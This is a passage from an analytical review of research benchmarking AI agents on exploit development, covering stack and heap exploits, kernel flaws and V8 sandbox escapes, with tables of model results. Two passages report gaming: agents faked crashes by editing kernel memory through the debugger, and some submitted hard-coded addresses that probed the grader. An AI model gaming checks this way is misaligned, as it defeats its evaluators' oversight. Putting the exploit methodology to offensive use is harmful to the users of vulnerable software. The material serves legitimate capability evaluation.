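The models had source code but no output from a running program. Their only feedback came from another language model, which read each attempt and wrote a new prompt asking for improvements. This continued for up to 15 rounds. Jin and colleagues then counted the mistakes in the final code by comparing it with solutions they had written by hand.

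Some models solved the format-string and file-race exercises in their original form. After the researchers replaced variable and function names with generic ones, no model solved any of the five exercises. GPT-4o came closest, usually making one or two mistakes per attempt.

Only some of the mistakes fit the argument about runtime state. In the library-code exercise, every attempt got a distance on the stack wrong. This distance depends on the compiled layout, and a debugger would have revealed it, though Jin and colleagues suspect that poor arithmetic may also have contributed. In each race exercise, 60% of the attempts ran the attack only once, although a race usually takes many tries to win. In one of these exercises, 60% of the attempts also added locks, which prevent the race that the attack needs. These mistakes are misunderstandings of how the attack works, and seeing the program's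 memory would not necessarily have corrected them. The percentages are based on about ten attempts per exercise.

*PwnGPT* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 19 compiled programs from hacking contests. Ten had stack overflows, five had format-string flaws, two had integer overflows and two had heap flaws. Only one of the 19 was compiled so that the system could load its code at a random address. In the baseline test, each model received the program as decompiled C code and had to write an exploit.

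Peng and colleagues then divided the work among three modules. An analysis module selects the important functions and lists facts such as which defenses are enabled. A generation module has the model write an exploit in a fixed format. A verification module runs the exploit and, if it fails, gives the model an analysis of the error so it can try again.

With this system, OpenAI's o1-preview went from 5 of the 19 programs (26.3%) to 11 (57.9%), and GPT-4o went from 4 (21.1%) to 7 (36.8%). The improvement seems to come mainly from better-prepared input. When Peng and colleagues tried the verification module for up to two rounds on a weaker model's failed exploits, it got code to run in 3 of 30 attempts but never made an unworkable exploit workable.

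These percentages overstate how many exploits worked. Five experts judged the results by majority vote and agreed to overlook certain errors, including wrong stack offsets. Peng and colleagues explain that the models often left out some of the data in memory when calculating these offsets. An exploit with a wrong offset will usually fail, so the experts excused the sort of mistake we would expect if reasoning about the running program is the hard part. The 57.9% figure therefore also overstates how well models predict runtime state.

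No model solved either heap program. Peng and colleagues concluded that models "do not truly understand the memory management of computer systems". I think two programs are too few to support that conclusion, particularly when the models could not inspect the heap. Peng and colleagues planned to add an environment that would retrieve the contents of the stack and heap.

The security company Forescout ran a broader test between February and April 2025, which it said covered more than 50 models. In two tasks, models had to find a flaw in a few hundred lines of code; 48% failed the first and 55% failed the second. In the other two, they had to write exploits for small programs from an online hacking game; 66% failed on a program with a stack overflow and 93% failed on one with a format-string flaw.

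Forescout's 93% failure rate on the second exploit task includes models that never attempted it, because most of those that failed the first task did not go on to the second. The rate is based on three successes among 44 models, which excludes 12 from underground forums and similar places that Forescout could not test. According to Forescout's published results, about 16 models attempted the second task, so nearly one in five of those succeeded.

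The models could not run the program in this test, so the researcher ran the commands they suggested and pasted the results into the chat. The researcher also steered the models away from approaches that could not work and fixed small errors. Claude Sonnet 3.7's exploit for the first program tried too narrow a range of addresses, and it worked after the researcher widened the range without telling the model. On the second program, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed after more than two hours of conversation and succeeded on its third attempt, again with minor corrections. The successes therefore show what a model and a knowledgeable person could do together. Forescout also saw tasks that were difficult in February become more feasible with the newest models by April, so its failure rates were already becoming outdated when it published them.

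Some researchers were still grading exploits by reading them in 2026. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 17 models draft exploits from descriptions of known vulnerabilities of various kinds. GPT-5.2 compared each draft with a published exploit, without running either. On flaws that let an attacker run code, OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 16.96 out of 26, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The scores also counted qualities such as documentation and safety, so the ranking doesn't measure exploit skill alone. Neither a model nor a grader can confirm that an address is right just by reading the code. Chen and colleagues recommend that future work run the exploits.

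### Prediction and agents

A model's score without tools is weak evidence of what it can do as an agent. Meta's team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models with and without the Python execution records. Adding the records raised the score for predicting outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. But on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes problems in real software and can run the code, the score was almost unchanged, at 18.6% without the records and 18.4% with them.

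*ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) shows the effect of checking a model's programs and reporting failures. It tested 14 open models on writing programs for five unfamiliar machines taken from programming games, one of which has only a single instruction. The task somewhat resembles programming a weird machine, except that the model receives a full description of the rules. The best model, Gemma-4 31B, solved 23 of 92 tasks on its first attempt and 56 within five attempts, when each failure returned an error message or a comparison with the expected output. Phi-4-Reasoning's total rose from 1 to 24 tasks.

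Pola and colleagues did not measure how much of this gain came from having more attempts. Many first attempts failed because of invalid syntax, which is easier to correct from an error message than a mistaken idea about memory is.

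## What changes when a model can run and inspect the program

An agent with a shell and a debugger can look up most runtime state instead of predicting it. It forms a hypothesis about memory, runs the program on an input that tests the hypothesis, reads the debugger's output or the crash report, and revises. It repeats this until an oracle confirms that the input achieved the required result or the budget runs out.

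Most of the observations come from two tools, debuggers and sanitizers. A debugger pauses the program at a chosen point, called a breakpoint, and shows the contents of its variables, registers and memory. A sanitizer is a set of checks, added by the compiler to a test build, that stops the program at the first invalid memory access it detects and reports which block of memory the access hit. Without a sanitizer, a program can run for a long time after the corruption before anything visibly goes wrong.

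### The loop on the toy allocator

The agent reads the source code of the document viewer from the earlier example, which has eight memory slots. It sees that the viewer creates the flawed buffer and then the comment, and guesses that the two will be next to each other in memory. It writes a document that overflows the buffer. The viewer crashes while drawing the toolbar, so the guess was probably wrong.

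The agent then sets breakpoints where the viewer creates each object and prints the addresses. The buffer is in slot 3, the toolbar in slot 4 and the comment in slot 5. From a log of every request to the allocator, the agent learns that this is because the viewer created an update notice at start-up, which took slot 2. The agent changes the document, runs it again and checks whether the overflow has replaced the address stored in the comment. If it has, this stage works. If the agent doesn't know the allocator's rules, it can learn them the same way, by releasing two objects, requesting one and seeing which slot it gets.

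A model that can run and inspect the program can measure slot numbers, the order in which slots are reused and the distance between two functions, instead of inferring them. Random addresses change on every run, so the exploit still needs an address leak.

The agent still has to decide what to measure, because a real program has thousands of blocks and the evidence may be far from the crash. *DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash in an interpreter for the Ruby language. The crash report pointed to one file, but the mistake was in another, where the interpreter had removed a function without clearing it from a cache. The function containing the mistake had finished long before the crash and did not appear in the report. An agent limited to the report and the source code got no further than the crash site. The paper's own agent, which repairs flaws instead of exploiting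 them, used the debugger to find that a pointer was stale, then traced it back to the cache.

Failures without a crash are harder to diagnose. If the slot after the buffer had been empty, the overflow would have changed nothing the viewer uses, and the agent would have seen only that the comment kept its old address. That could mean that the buffer never overflowed, the overflow was too short, or the comment was somewhere else. The agent would need a different measurement to check each explanation.

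The stages also constrain one another. The comment is a useful neighbor only because it stores an address that the viewer will later follow. A block of plain text would fit the same slot but contain no address to follow. Bajaj and colleagues found that their kernel agent could not tell whether a primitive suited its purpose until it hit an error, whereas a trained expert could rule out bad choices beforehand. The loop can replace some of that foresight with trial and error, but this takes more runs.

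### Giving models tools and taking them away

The first well-known test of this idea was Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) built at Project Zero, Google's security research team. They used two sets of memory-corruption tasks from Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. In the original benchmark, a model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single input string, without writing out any reasoning. Naptime let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. It also checked each answer automatically and allowed several independent attempts of up to 16 steps each.

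The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tasks. The second result was partly an accident of the benchmark. Many of those programs contained an unrelated check that a model could easily crash, and the best score fell to 0.58 once Glazunov and Brand removed it. Their results for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model on the overflow tasks, allow a fairer comparison:

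| Tasks | Original prompt, one try | Original prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, one try | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the overflow tasks, one try with Naptime beat 20 tries without it, so extra attempts don't explain the gain. On the second set, one try with Naptime helped only a little, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with it (0.22) than with the original prompt (0.27). We can't tell from the experiment how much the debugger contributed, because the models gained tools, feedback and room to reason together. The tasks were also small synthetic programs, and the second set required only a crash.

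Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues built EnIGMA, a 2025 agent for hacking-contest puzzles that gave models an interactive debugger and a tool for communicating with a server. They concluded that such tools "substantially assist" models in finding vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues caution that contest puzzles are generally simpler than flaws in real software.

Li and colleagues' system, DrillAgent, tries to trigger real flaws in C and C++ programs. It compiles two copies of the program, one that records which lines run and one with a sanitizer. An agent first writes inputs that get close to the flawed code, using the record to see where the program rejected each one. In a second stage, it tries to trigger the flaw. In one case, DrillAgent crashed a video-processing library in the third round of this second stage. A general-purpose agent failed after 74 iterations, alternating between files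 that the library rejected and valid files that never reached the flaw. That agent could also run the program, but it mostly saw exit codes and messages such as "invalid file".

Li and colleagues tested how much the record contributed by removing it on 30 tasks that the full system had solved. The agent then solved 17. When they instead removed the initial analysis of what caused the flaw, it solved 15, so understanding the code mattered about as much as the feedback. Both drops are probably overestimates, because the test left out any tasks that the weaker versions could solve and the full system could not. A larger budget could also make up for weaker feedback. With about $1.50 per task, DrillAgent solved 15 of 60 randomly sampled tasks and the general-purpose agent solved 6. With no spending limit, the general-purpose agent solved 18.

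*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) went further and stopped its agents from running anything. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, success at triggering flaws in CyberGym fell from 31.5% to 14.3%. On Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag puzzles of many kinds, it fell from 59.1% to 17.5%. The Cybench drop is less informative because solving those puzzles usually requires running something. On CyberGym, an agent that only reads code can still write a correct input, and it did so nearly half as often as one that could test its work.

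Removing just the debugger has a smaller effect. Sun and colleagues' repair agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed 89.5% of 200 memory flaws with its full set of debugging tools and 77.0% without them, when it still had the sanitizer's crash report. Repairs of use-after-free flaws fell more than most, from 86.7% to 70.6% without the advanced debugging features, while repairs of stack overflows held up. This is expected because a use after free depends on the heap's history, while the bounds of a stack buffer are mostly visible in the code. However, the agent fixed five flaws only when it had no debugger, mostly because compiler optimization had made the debugger's readings inaccurate.

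*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that running the program is sometimes unnecessary. The researchers planted 610 single-line faults in short Python programs and asked three recent models to find them. Without running anything, the models located 98.2 to 99.9% of the faults, and 96.7 to 99.9% after the researchers rewrote the programs to look unfamiliar. Encouraging the models to use a debugger added at most 2.1 percentage points, and on the rewritten programs it used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. But each program came with an exact description of what it should do, and none depended on addresses or heap layout.

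| Experiment | Task | What the agent lost | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Trigger a known memory flaw | Record of which lines ran | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| He and colleagues | Trigger a known flaw (CyberGym) | Running the program | 31.5% | 14.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | Repair a memory flaw | All debugging tools | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Daxerer and colleagues | Locate a fault in short Python code (GPT-6 Luna, rewritten programs) | Running and debugging | 98.8% | 96.7% |

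None of these experiments tests complete memory-corruption exploits, but they suggest that being able to run the program matters more than having a debugger, and that both matter more when the source code omits more of the information the task requires. An exploit depends on more of that missing information than a crash does, so the effect on exploits may well be larger.

### How agents use a debugger

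Agents hardly ever debug by stepping through a program line by line. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws and asked them to trigger each flaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the agent could restart at will. The better of their two models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, succeeded on 56. It set breakpoints in 62 cases and inspected about five values per case. Across all runs of both models, Pu and colleagues counted three stepping commands. Daxerer and colleagues also found that when the debugger was optional, their models mostly ran short test scripts or just read the code, and still got most of the benefit.

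The kernel agents also needed few attempts, writing an average of 7.4 test programs per case and 4.9 in successful cases. Heelan's partly random search for heap layouts in PHP needed hundreds of thousands of attempts. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the agents probably needed fewer attempts partly because they used each result to decide what to try next.

In every failed case where the model had set breakpoints, the kernel reached at least one of them. Pu and colleagues conclude that reaching the relevant code was usually not the obstacle. The model could stop the kernel near the flaw and inspect its memory, but still failed to find the conditions that would trigger the flaw.

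Tools help only models that can use them well, and the tools' design matters too. Daxerer and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, access to Python's debugger lowered GPT-4o's success at repairing software but raised that of models trained to reason at length. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) argues that debuggers made for people suit agents poorly, and that agents would do better with compact summaries of the program's state.

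A debugger can also write to memory, so an agent can use it to produce a crash without using the flaw. In four of Pu and colleagues' cases, agents did this by altering the kernel's memory or calling its functions through the debugger. The researchers counted these as failures. An oracle therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't reach. In *Aftershock*, the agent developed each exploit on a machine it fully controlled, then submitted it to an evaluator that tried it on a fresh machine the agent couldn't see. The evaluator returned only a verdict and a brief reason for any failure.

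### Search with an automatic check

After agents wrote exploits for QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, Heelan argued that exploit development is an ideal task for this kind of loop. He expects the "industrialisation" of such work, in which a group's output will depend on how many tokens it can pay for rather than how many hackers it employs.

In his account, this requires that an agent can search for solutions without human help and check them quickly and accurately. To search, it needs an environment to work in, suitable tools and a model good enough to make sensible decisions about what to try next. Exploit development meets both conditions. An attacker can usually set up a copy of the target, and the tools are well known. Checking is simple because an exploit lets someone do something the program otherwise forbids. For example, if a program has no means of opening a network connection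 and one arrives after the exploit runs, the exploit worked.

The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* makes a similar argument, describing exploit outcomes as "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials" and noting that an agent never gets bored. It also reports doubts from experienced researchers. One expected layered defenses to keep exploits difficult and thought agents would depend heavily on specialized analysis tools. Another agreed that agents would produce working exploits for nearly everything, but noted that many techniques have never been written down, so models may not have learned them.

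Heelan's second property needs a qualification, because a check on the finished exploit is easy to build but gives little guidance while the exploit is being developed. Suppose an exploit has five stages, each with 100 plausible choices, only one of which works. An agent that can test only the whole exploit may have to try up to 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations, while one that can test each stage separately needs at most 500 trials. Real exploits involve fewer choices, those choices are less independent, and a good model skips most of the bad ones. Still, much of a debugger's value comes from splitting one very large search into several small ones.

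Heelan says his experiment is less informative about tasks that require part of the search to happen on the live target. He includes gaining initial access through an exploit, moving through a network, and stealing data. The search works best offline, where a failed attempt uses up only time and tokens. On a live target, a wrong move can alert the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. As an early sign of progress on such tasks, he suggests watching whether companies manage to automate running production systems, where a careless action can also do permanent damage.

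### Where the local copy stops helping

Observing the program does not fully answer the argument from runtime state. The agent no longer has to predict the state of one machine, but it does have to work out how other machines might differ. In the toy allocator, suppose the agent's own copy of the viewer always displays the update notice. One filler object is then enough to put the buffer and the comment side by side, in slots 5 and 6. Every test succeeds, and the agent could reasonably stop there. On a victim's machine without the notice, the filler goes into slot 2 and the buffer into slot 3, next to the toolbar, and the exploit fails. Two fillers work on both machines, but to find that out, the agent has to suspect that the notice might be absent and test that case.

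*Aftershock* contains real cases of this. One exploit worked when the agent launched it from a command line but failed after the agent packaged it as an app, because packaging changed the heap layout. Another worked only while a debugging aid paused one side of a race. Of the 38 kernel flaws that agents had triggered on Android, 17 led to exploits that passed on the unseen machine. In 16 of the other cases, the agent ran out of its $1,250 budget. In most of those runs, the agent had built some of the necessary primitives and spent the rest of the money trying to do without aids that existed only on the development machine, such as a hidden address read from a debugger. In two of them, a complete exploit had already worked locally.

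Adapting an exploit to a different target is much easier when the attacker can get a copy of that target. The agents adapted the 17 working exploits to other kernel versions in all 34 attempts. They also succeeded in 12 of 14 trials on Pixel phones, where they could test on the phone itself. Timing differences caused both failures, which involved the same flaw. Anyone can buy a phone or download a browser, but an attacker may be unable to copy a company's server if it runs a private program with settings that no outsider knows.

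Kernels are also harder to observe than ordinary programs because a mistake can crash the whole machine, including the debugger session. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which concerns repairing kernel crashes, reports that compiling and testing a single patch takes 30 minutes or more. Attackers mostly avoid that delay because they don't change the kernel. In Pu and colleagues' tests, which used virtual machines that restarted from a saved state, successful runs with the better model took 12 minutes on average. Race conditions were a bigger obstacle. The model triggered 29% of the flaws that involved a race and 64% of the others. Pausing a thread to inspect it also changes the timing that the agent is trying to understand.

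Some attacks allow only one try, so an exploit's reliability matters. The 17 exploits in *Aftershock* had a median success rate of 90% over ten trials each. Seven worked every time, but one worked in only three trials and another in only one. Ten trials give a rough estimate, since an exploit with a true success rate of 74% would still pass all ten about once in 20. An attacker with a copy of the target can run hundreds of trials beforehand and discard the unreliable exploits, but the victim's machine may still differ from the copy in a way that makes the exploit fail.

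## Experiments that record the stage at which models fail

On a pass-or-fail test, an agent that never found the flaw scores the same zero as one that completed every stage but the last. Two studies from 2026 recorded how far failed attempts got. Fujiwara and colleagues had experts read the agents' logs, while Lee and Brumley built an automatic check for each stage.

### Twenty-eight contest puzzles

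Fujiwara and colleagues tested two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI running GPT-5.3, on 28 exploitation puzzles from 11 public hacking contests held between September 2025 and March 2026. Both models' training data ended before the contests began, so neither is likely to have seen the puzzles or their solutions. Each flawed program ran as a network service in its own container. The agent worked in a separate container, so it had to attack the service over the network and retrieve a random flag. It got up to three attempts of an hour each.

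Two people with at least five years' experience writing exploits independently read the log of each failed run and marked the last stage the agent had completed. The stages were finding the flaw, confirming it with a proof of concept, leaking an address, building a primitive, and reaching the goal. Each cell below gives the number of puzzles for Claude Code, then for Codex CLI.

| Type of puzzle | Puzzles | Found the flaw | Leaked an address | Built a primitive | Solved |
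|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, no heap exploitation | 10 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
| Ordinary programs, heap exploitation | 7 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 2 |
| Operating-system kernel | 6 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| JavaScript engine | 3 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Escape from a virtual machine | 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| All | 28 | 27 / 26 | 15 / 18 | 12 / 19 | 11 / 16 |

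Both agents also produced a working proof of concept on 26 puzzles, so they rarely failed before the address leak. Claude Code then failed to leak an address on 11 puzzles and Codex CLI on 8. When an agent did leak an address, it usually solved the puzzle. Claude Code solved 11 of 15 (73%) and Codex CLI solved 16 of 18 (89%). Codex CLI built a primitive on one more puzzle than it leaked an address on, which is possible because the leak doesn't have to come first.

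The table suggests that address randomization stopped agents mainly where they had to gain control of the heap, or of something as complicated as a kernel or a JavaScript engine, before they could read an address. On the ten ordinary programs that needed no heap exploitation, each agent leaked an address nine times, so randomization alone hardly slowed them down. Fujiwara and colleagues take the results as evidence for a broader claim, that randomization remains an effective barrier against agents.

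### Skipped stages and unnoticed damage

The failures mainly followed two patterns. In the first, an agent tried to go straight from the flaw to the goal, skipping the steps between. Codex CLI did this on a puzzle with a use-after-free flaw in a JavaScript interpreter. It overwrote a function pointer, which let it control where the processor would jump next, but it had not leaked an address, so it had no valid destination to use. The program crashed, and the agent had to redesign its exploit from scratch and ran out of time.

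The second pattern is unnoticed heap damage, as in the puzzle mentioned earlier. A second thread kept writing encrypted data into a block that the program had already freed, which corrupted the allocator's list of free blocks. Because of this damage, Claude Code's later attempts to leak a heap address and build a write primitive all failed, and the agent never identified the cause, even though it was present in memory.

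A few months earlier, much the same team had seen related habits in agents solving reverse-engineering puzzles, which involve working out what a compiled program does. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 24 puzzles and identified four weaknesses. Two of these were treating a tool's output or an early guess as established fact, and sticking with a plan after repeated setbacks. A lack of readable code was not among the four. When the researchers removed the decompiler, which produces readable code, Claude Code went from 15 solved puzzles to 17, and Codex CLI stayed at 14. Preventing the agents from observing the running program hindered them more. On one puzzle, no agent found a way to debug the program and all of them failed, though the success rate among human contestants was also 0.0%.

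Fujiwara and colleagues note that their agents exploited many types of flaw, and suggest that the main obstacle is therefore hidden runtime state rather than the type of flaw. Their results support the claim about hidden state better than the claim about flaw type. Counting each agent's result separately, the agents solved 16 of 20 ordinary puzzles that didn't involve heap exploitation but only 2 of 14 that did, so the type of puzzle clearly mattered. Heap flaws also depend most on a hidden history of requests, so the two explanations largely overlap here. Neither explanation neatly fits the kernel results, because the agents solved 7 of 12 kernel puzzles even though kernels have complex allocators and many things happening at once.

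### More time, and the logs of earlier failures

In the first of two follow-up experiments, the researchers retried the unsolved puzzles and allowed two hours per attempt. Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 of the 28 puzzles and Codex CLI's from 16 to 23, although the hardest heap and kernel puzzles remained unsolved. Some of this gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the longer time limit, since the agents retried only unsolved puzzles and their totals could not fall. Even so, address randomization does not reliably stop an agent that can solve 23 of the puzzles with two hours per attempt.

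In the second experiment, each agent received the logs of its own failed attempts on eight of the hardest puzzles. The agents' combined success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, and they solved five puzzles they had not solved before. The researchers chose these puzzles because the agents had failed at them, so a rerun would probably have gone slightly better even without the logs, but hardly by that much.

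The second result is more interesting for the runtime argument. A log from an earlier attempt records which plans failed and roughly how, but it doesn't contain the addresses the server will use next time, because those change. If this information is enough to raise success from 2% to 26%, many of the original failures came from bad plans or misread evidence, and the agent already had most of the facts it needed. Fujiwara and colleagues also describe the improvement as a correction of strategy. They recommend splitting the work into sub-goals that an agent must complete one at a time, checking the allocator's state after each.

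### A check for every rung

ExploitBench comes close to following that recommendation. Lee and Brumley list 16 abilities in five tiers, with tier 5 the lowest, and tell the model about these abilities at the start.

| Tier | Abilities | How the grader checks them |
|---|---|---|
| 5: coverage | 2 | Records whether the submission ran the patched function and the patched lines |
| 4: triggering | 3 | Runs the submission on the vulnerable and the fixed build and compares the crashes and sanitizer reports |
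| 3: primitives inside the V8 heap sandbox | 4 | Sets a random challenge, such as reading a number from a place in the sandbox that the grader has just chosen |
| 2: general primitives | 5 | Sets similar challenges outside the sandbox, and checks that each leaked address lies in the right region |
| 1: control | 2 | Checks that the processor jumped to a randomly placed page, and that the exploit made a system call unavailable to JavaScript |

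The random challenges stop an agent from earning credit for an unproven claim or a lucky crash. For example, an exploit has to return a random 32-bit number to show that it can read memory, and a blind guess would match that number about once in 4.3 billion tries. The grader then repeats the challenge in two more rounds with different objects and positions, so an exploit that depends on an address from one run will fail in the next.

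An audit of 615 agent runs flagged 429 submissions that contained a fixed address, and none earned credit. Some were obviously tests of the grader, such as Lee and Brumley's example, which used the placeholder 0x12345678. Others used an address that the agent had actually seen once and wrongly assumed would always be valid.

An agent could ask for grading as often as it liked during its 300 turns. The grader listed only the abilities the agent had demonstrated, without explaining failures, and kept credit for each ability once the agent had shown it. This makes the search easier than if the grader checked only the finished exploit. In the earlier example of five stages with 100 choices each, the agent would need much closer to 500 trials than to ten billion. An attacker would have to build such intermediate checks or make do with a debugger.

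Lee and Brumley explain on the benchmark's website that the flaws come from a list, kept by V8's security team, of flaws that people are known to have exploited. A model therefore can't have failed because the flaw was harmless. But there may be no known way to get past the sandbox from that flaw, because an earlier exploit may not have had to go that far.

### The largest loss is at the sandbox

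The main results cover nine models run in the same plain scaffold. Eight were publicly available, and the ninth, Claude Mythos Preview, was a research model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Each model had three runs per flaw, and the table counts a flaw at a tier if any run reached that tier. The percentages give each count as a share of the count before it.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the sandbox | Past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
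|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 (90%) | 35 (95%) | 21 (60%) | 18 (86%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 (66%) | 13 (48%) | 2 (15%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 (58%) | 16 (70%) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 (59%) | 12 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 (51%) | 10 (48%) | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 (34%) | 3 (23%) | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 (39%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
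| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 (15%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 (13%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column mostly measures whether a model can read the patch. The percentages are approximate, because the grader checks each ability separately and a model can build a primitive from a flaw that never produced a crash. GPT-5.5 took control of execution on one flaw but didn't get its own code to run. These results are from May 2026. By June, LLM Stats listed a later model, Claude Fable 5, with a score of 0.78 on the benchmark.

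Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview "exhibits no boundary inside the ladder", and put its chance of getting past the sandbox, once it has a primitive inside, at essentially 1. But they calculate this only for the 21 flaws where the model had already got past the sandbox, so a result near 1 was almost certain. Mythos Preview built a primitive inside the sandbox for 35 flaws and failed to get past the sandbox on 14 of them. It failed on four flaws at the triggering step, two at the next step and three at the last. The sandbox is therefore the largest obstacle for Mythos Preview too, though a much smaller one than for the other models. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic call the sandbox "the next capability cliff".

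The table counts the best of three runs, which also makes the sandbox look like less of an obstacle than it was in a typical run. Of Mythos Preview's 123 runs, 99 built a primitive inside the sandbox, and 41 of those got past it. That is 41%, compared with 60% in the table.

Lee and Brumley think the public models had reached a limit in their reasoning, so a larger turn budget would not have helped. They observe that failed runs ended with very different numbers of turns left, instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit, and that each stage takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before. The second observation doesn't fit well with their own timings, in which Mythos Preview's successful runs reached the patched code after 63 turns on average, a first primitive inside the sandbox after 139, and a first general primitive after 206. The last figure has a standard deviation of 67 turns,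 so some runs probably did hit the limit before reaching a general primitive. The first observation is sounder, but a model that stops early may have given up on something it could have done.

Published accounts conflict on who ran the tests of Mythos Preview. Lee and Brumley state that they ran all the experiments and that Anthropic only supplied credits. Cheng and colleagues state that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Because the grading was automatic, there is little room to interpret the results generously. But Lee and Brumley have published transcripts only for the public models, so outsiders cannot check the Mythos Preview results, the most important row of the table, in the same way.

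### Why JIT flaws stopped most models

Among the public models, the type of flaw predicted success fairly well. They did best on type confusions in WebAssembly, where several built primitives inside the sandbox. Lee and Brumley report that no public model built one from a flaw in the JIT compiler.

A WebAssembly type confusion is comparatively self-contained because the type system is small, most of the relevant code is in one place, and the route from the confusion to a first primitive is short and well documented. A flaw in the JIT compiler, by contrast, may appear only after several optimization passes have each changed the function, and a different order of passes can make it unreachable. Whether the flaw appears also depends on when V8 compiles the function. A model has to track all this to know whether its script has triggered the flaw.

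The model also learns little from running the program, because JIT flaws rarely cause a crash. A sanitizer therefore usually reports nothing, and the vulnerable and fixed builds may appear to behave alike. An agent in ExploitBench could have looked more closely, since it had the full source code and was allowed to add instrumentation and rebuild the engine, but it first had to suspect that something had gone wrong in a run that looked normal. Similarly, in the heap puzzle, Claude Code never noticed the damaged list of free blocks.

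Lee and Brumley report that the type of flaw largely stopped mattering for Mythos Preview. Its 18 full successes included six WebAssembly type confusions, three flaws in what they call the JIT-compiler family, and nine from a "historical baseline cohort". The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. The last group is defined by where the flaws came from rather than by their type, so half of the successes can't show whether type mattered. Only one of the three labels in the JIT family names a JIT compiler. The other two refer to V8's interpreter and to a feature of the JavaScript language. It is safer to conclude that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws outside the group that suited the public models.

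Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose publicly known exploits depended partly on chance. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. One would not expect such a reliable exploit from a model that can only guess at what is in memory while the program runs, though this is a single case.

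### Coaching and vendor scaffolds

Lee and Brumley also ran the benchmark in two other configurations. In the first, which added coaching, the scaffold sent the model a reminder when it had gone 50 turns without asking for a grade, when it had used three-quarters of its turns, and when it tried to stop early. The second, which they ran only for GPT-5.5, replaced the plain scaffold with OpenAI's Codex CLI. The website lists a fourth configuration that is not in the paper, Codex CLI with coaching.

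| GPT-5.5 configuration | Primitive inside the sandbox | Past the sandbox | Ran its own code | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Plain scaffold with coaching | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex CLI | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Codex CLI with coaching | 32 | 10 | 2 | $25 |

Lee and Brumley describe the benefit of Codex CLI as real but small, amounting to one extra ability on one flaw, which is a fair summary of the first three rows. In the fourth row, however, GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on ten flaws instead of two, at half the cost per run of the plain scaffold. Much of the model's apparent limit was therefore due to the scaffold it ran in. It remained well behind Mythos Preview, which got past the sandbox on 21 flaws without help.

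Ten flaws is also far fewer than the number given in the security company Bugcrowd's announcement of the benchmark. Brumley, who works for both Bugcrowd and Carnegie Mellon University, wrote there that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for around half of the flaws. The best configuration bypassed it for 24%. His figure is closer to the share of flaws for which the coached model built a primitive *inside* the sandbox (22 of 41).

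Coaching did not help every model. With coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the stage of primitives inside the sandbox on 8 flaws, down from 16, but it also reached the patched code on only 29, down from 40. Lee and Brumley recorded about three times as many failed calls to the model's provider in the coached runs, which ended them early, so the drop is probably weak evidence about the effect of coaching. Coaching had a mixed effect on Mythos Preview, which got past the sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21 but ran its own code on 16 instead of 18. Counting both sets of runs, it ran its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws.

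The scaffold also mattered in a test by Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, in which agents had to build one specified primitive from a known flaw in the Linux or Windows kernel. When the agents started from an existing proof of concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of 25 Linux tasks in the Claude Code scaffold and 10 of 25 in the OpenCode scaffold, with the same prompt, tools and limit on tool calls. Based on the logs, Jang and colleagues attribute the gap to how each scaffold used the results of failed runs in the next attempt. On the Windows tasks, the model did about equally well in the two scaffolds, solving 5 and 6 of 20.

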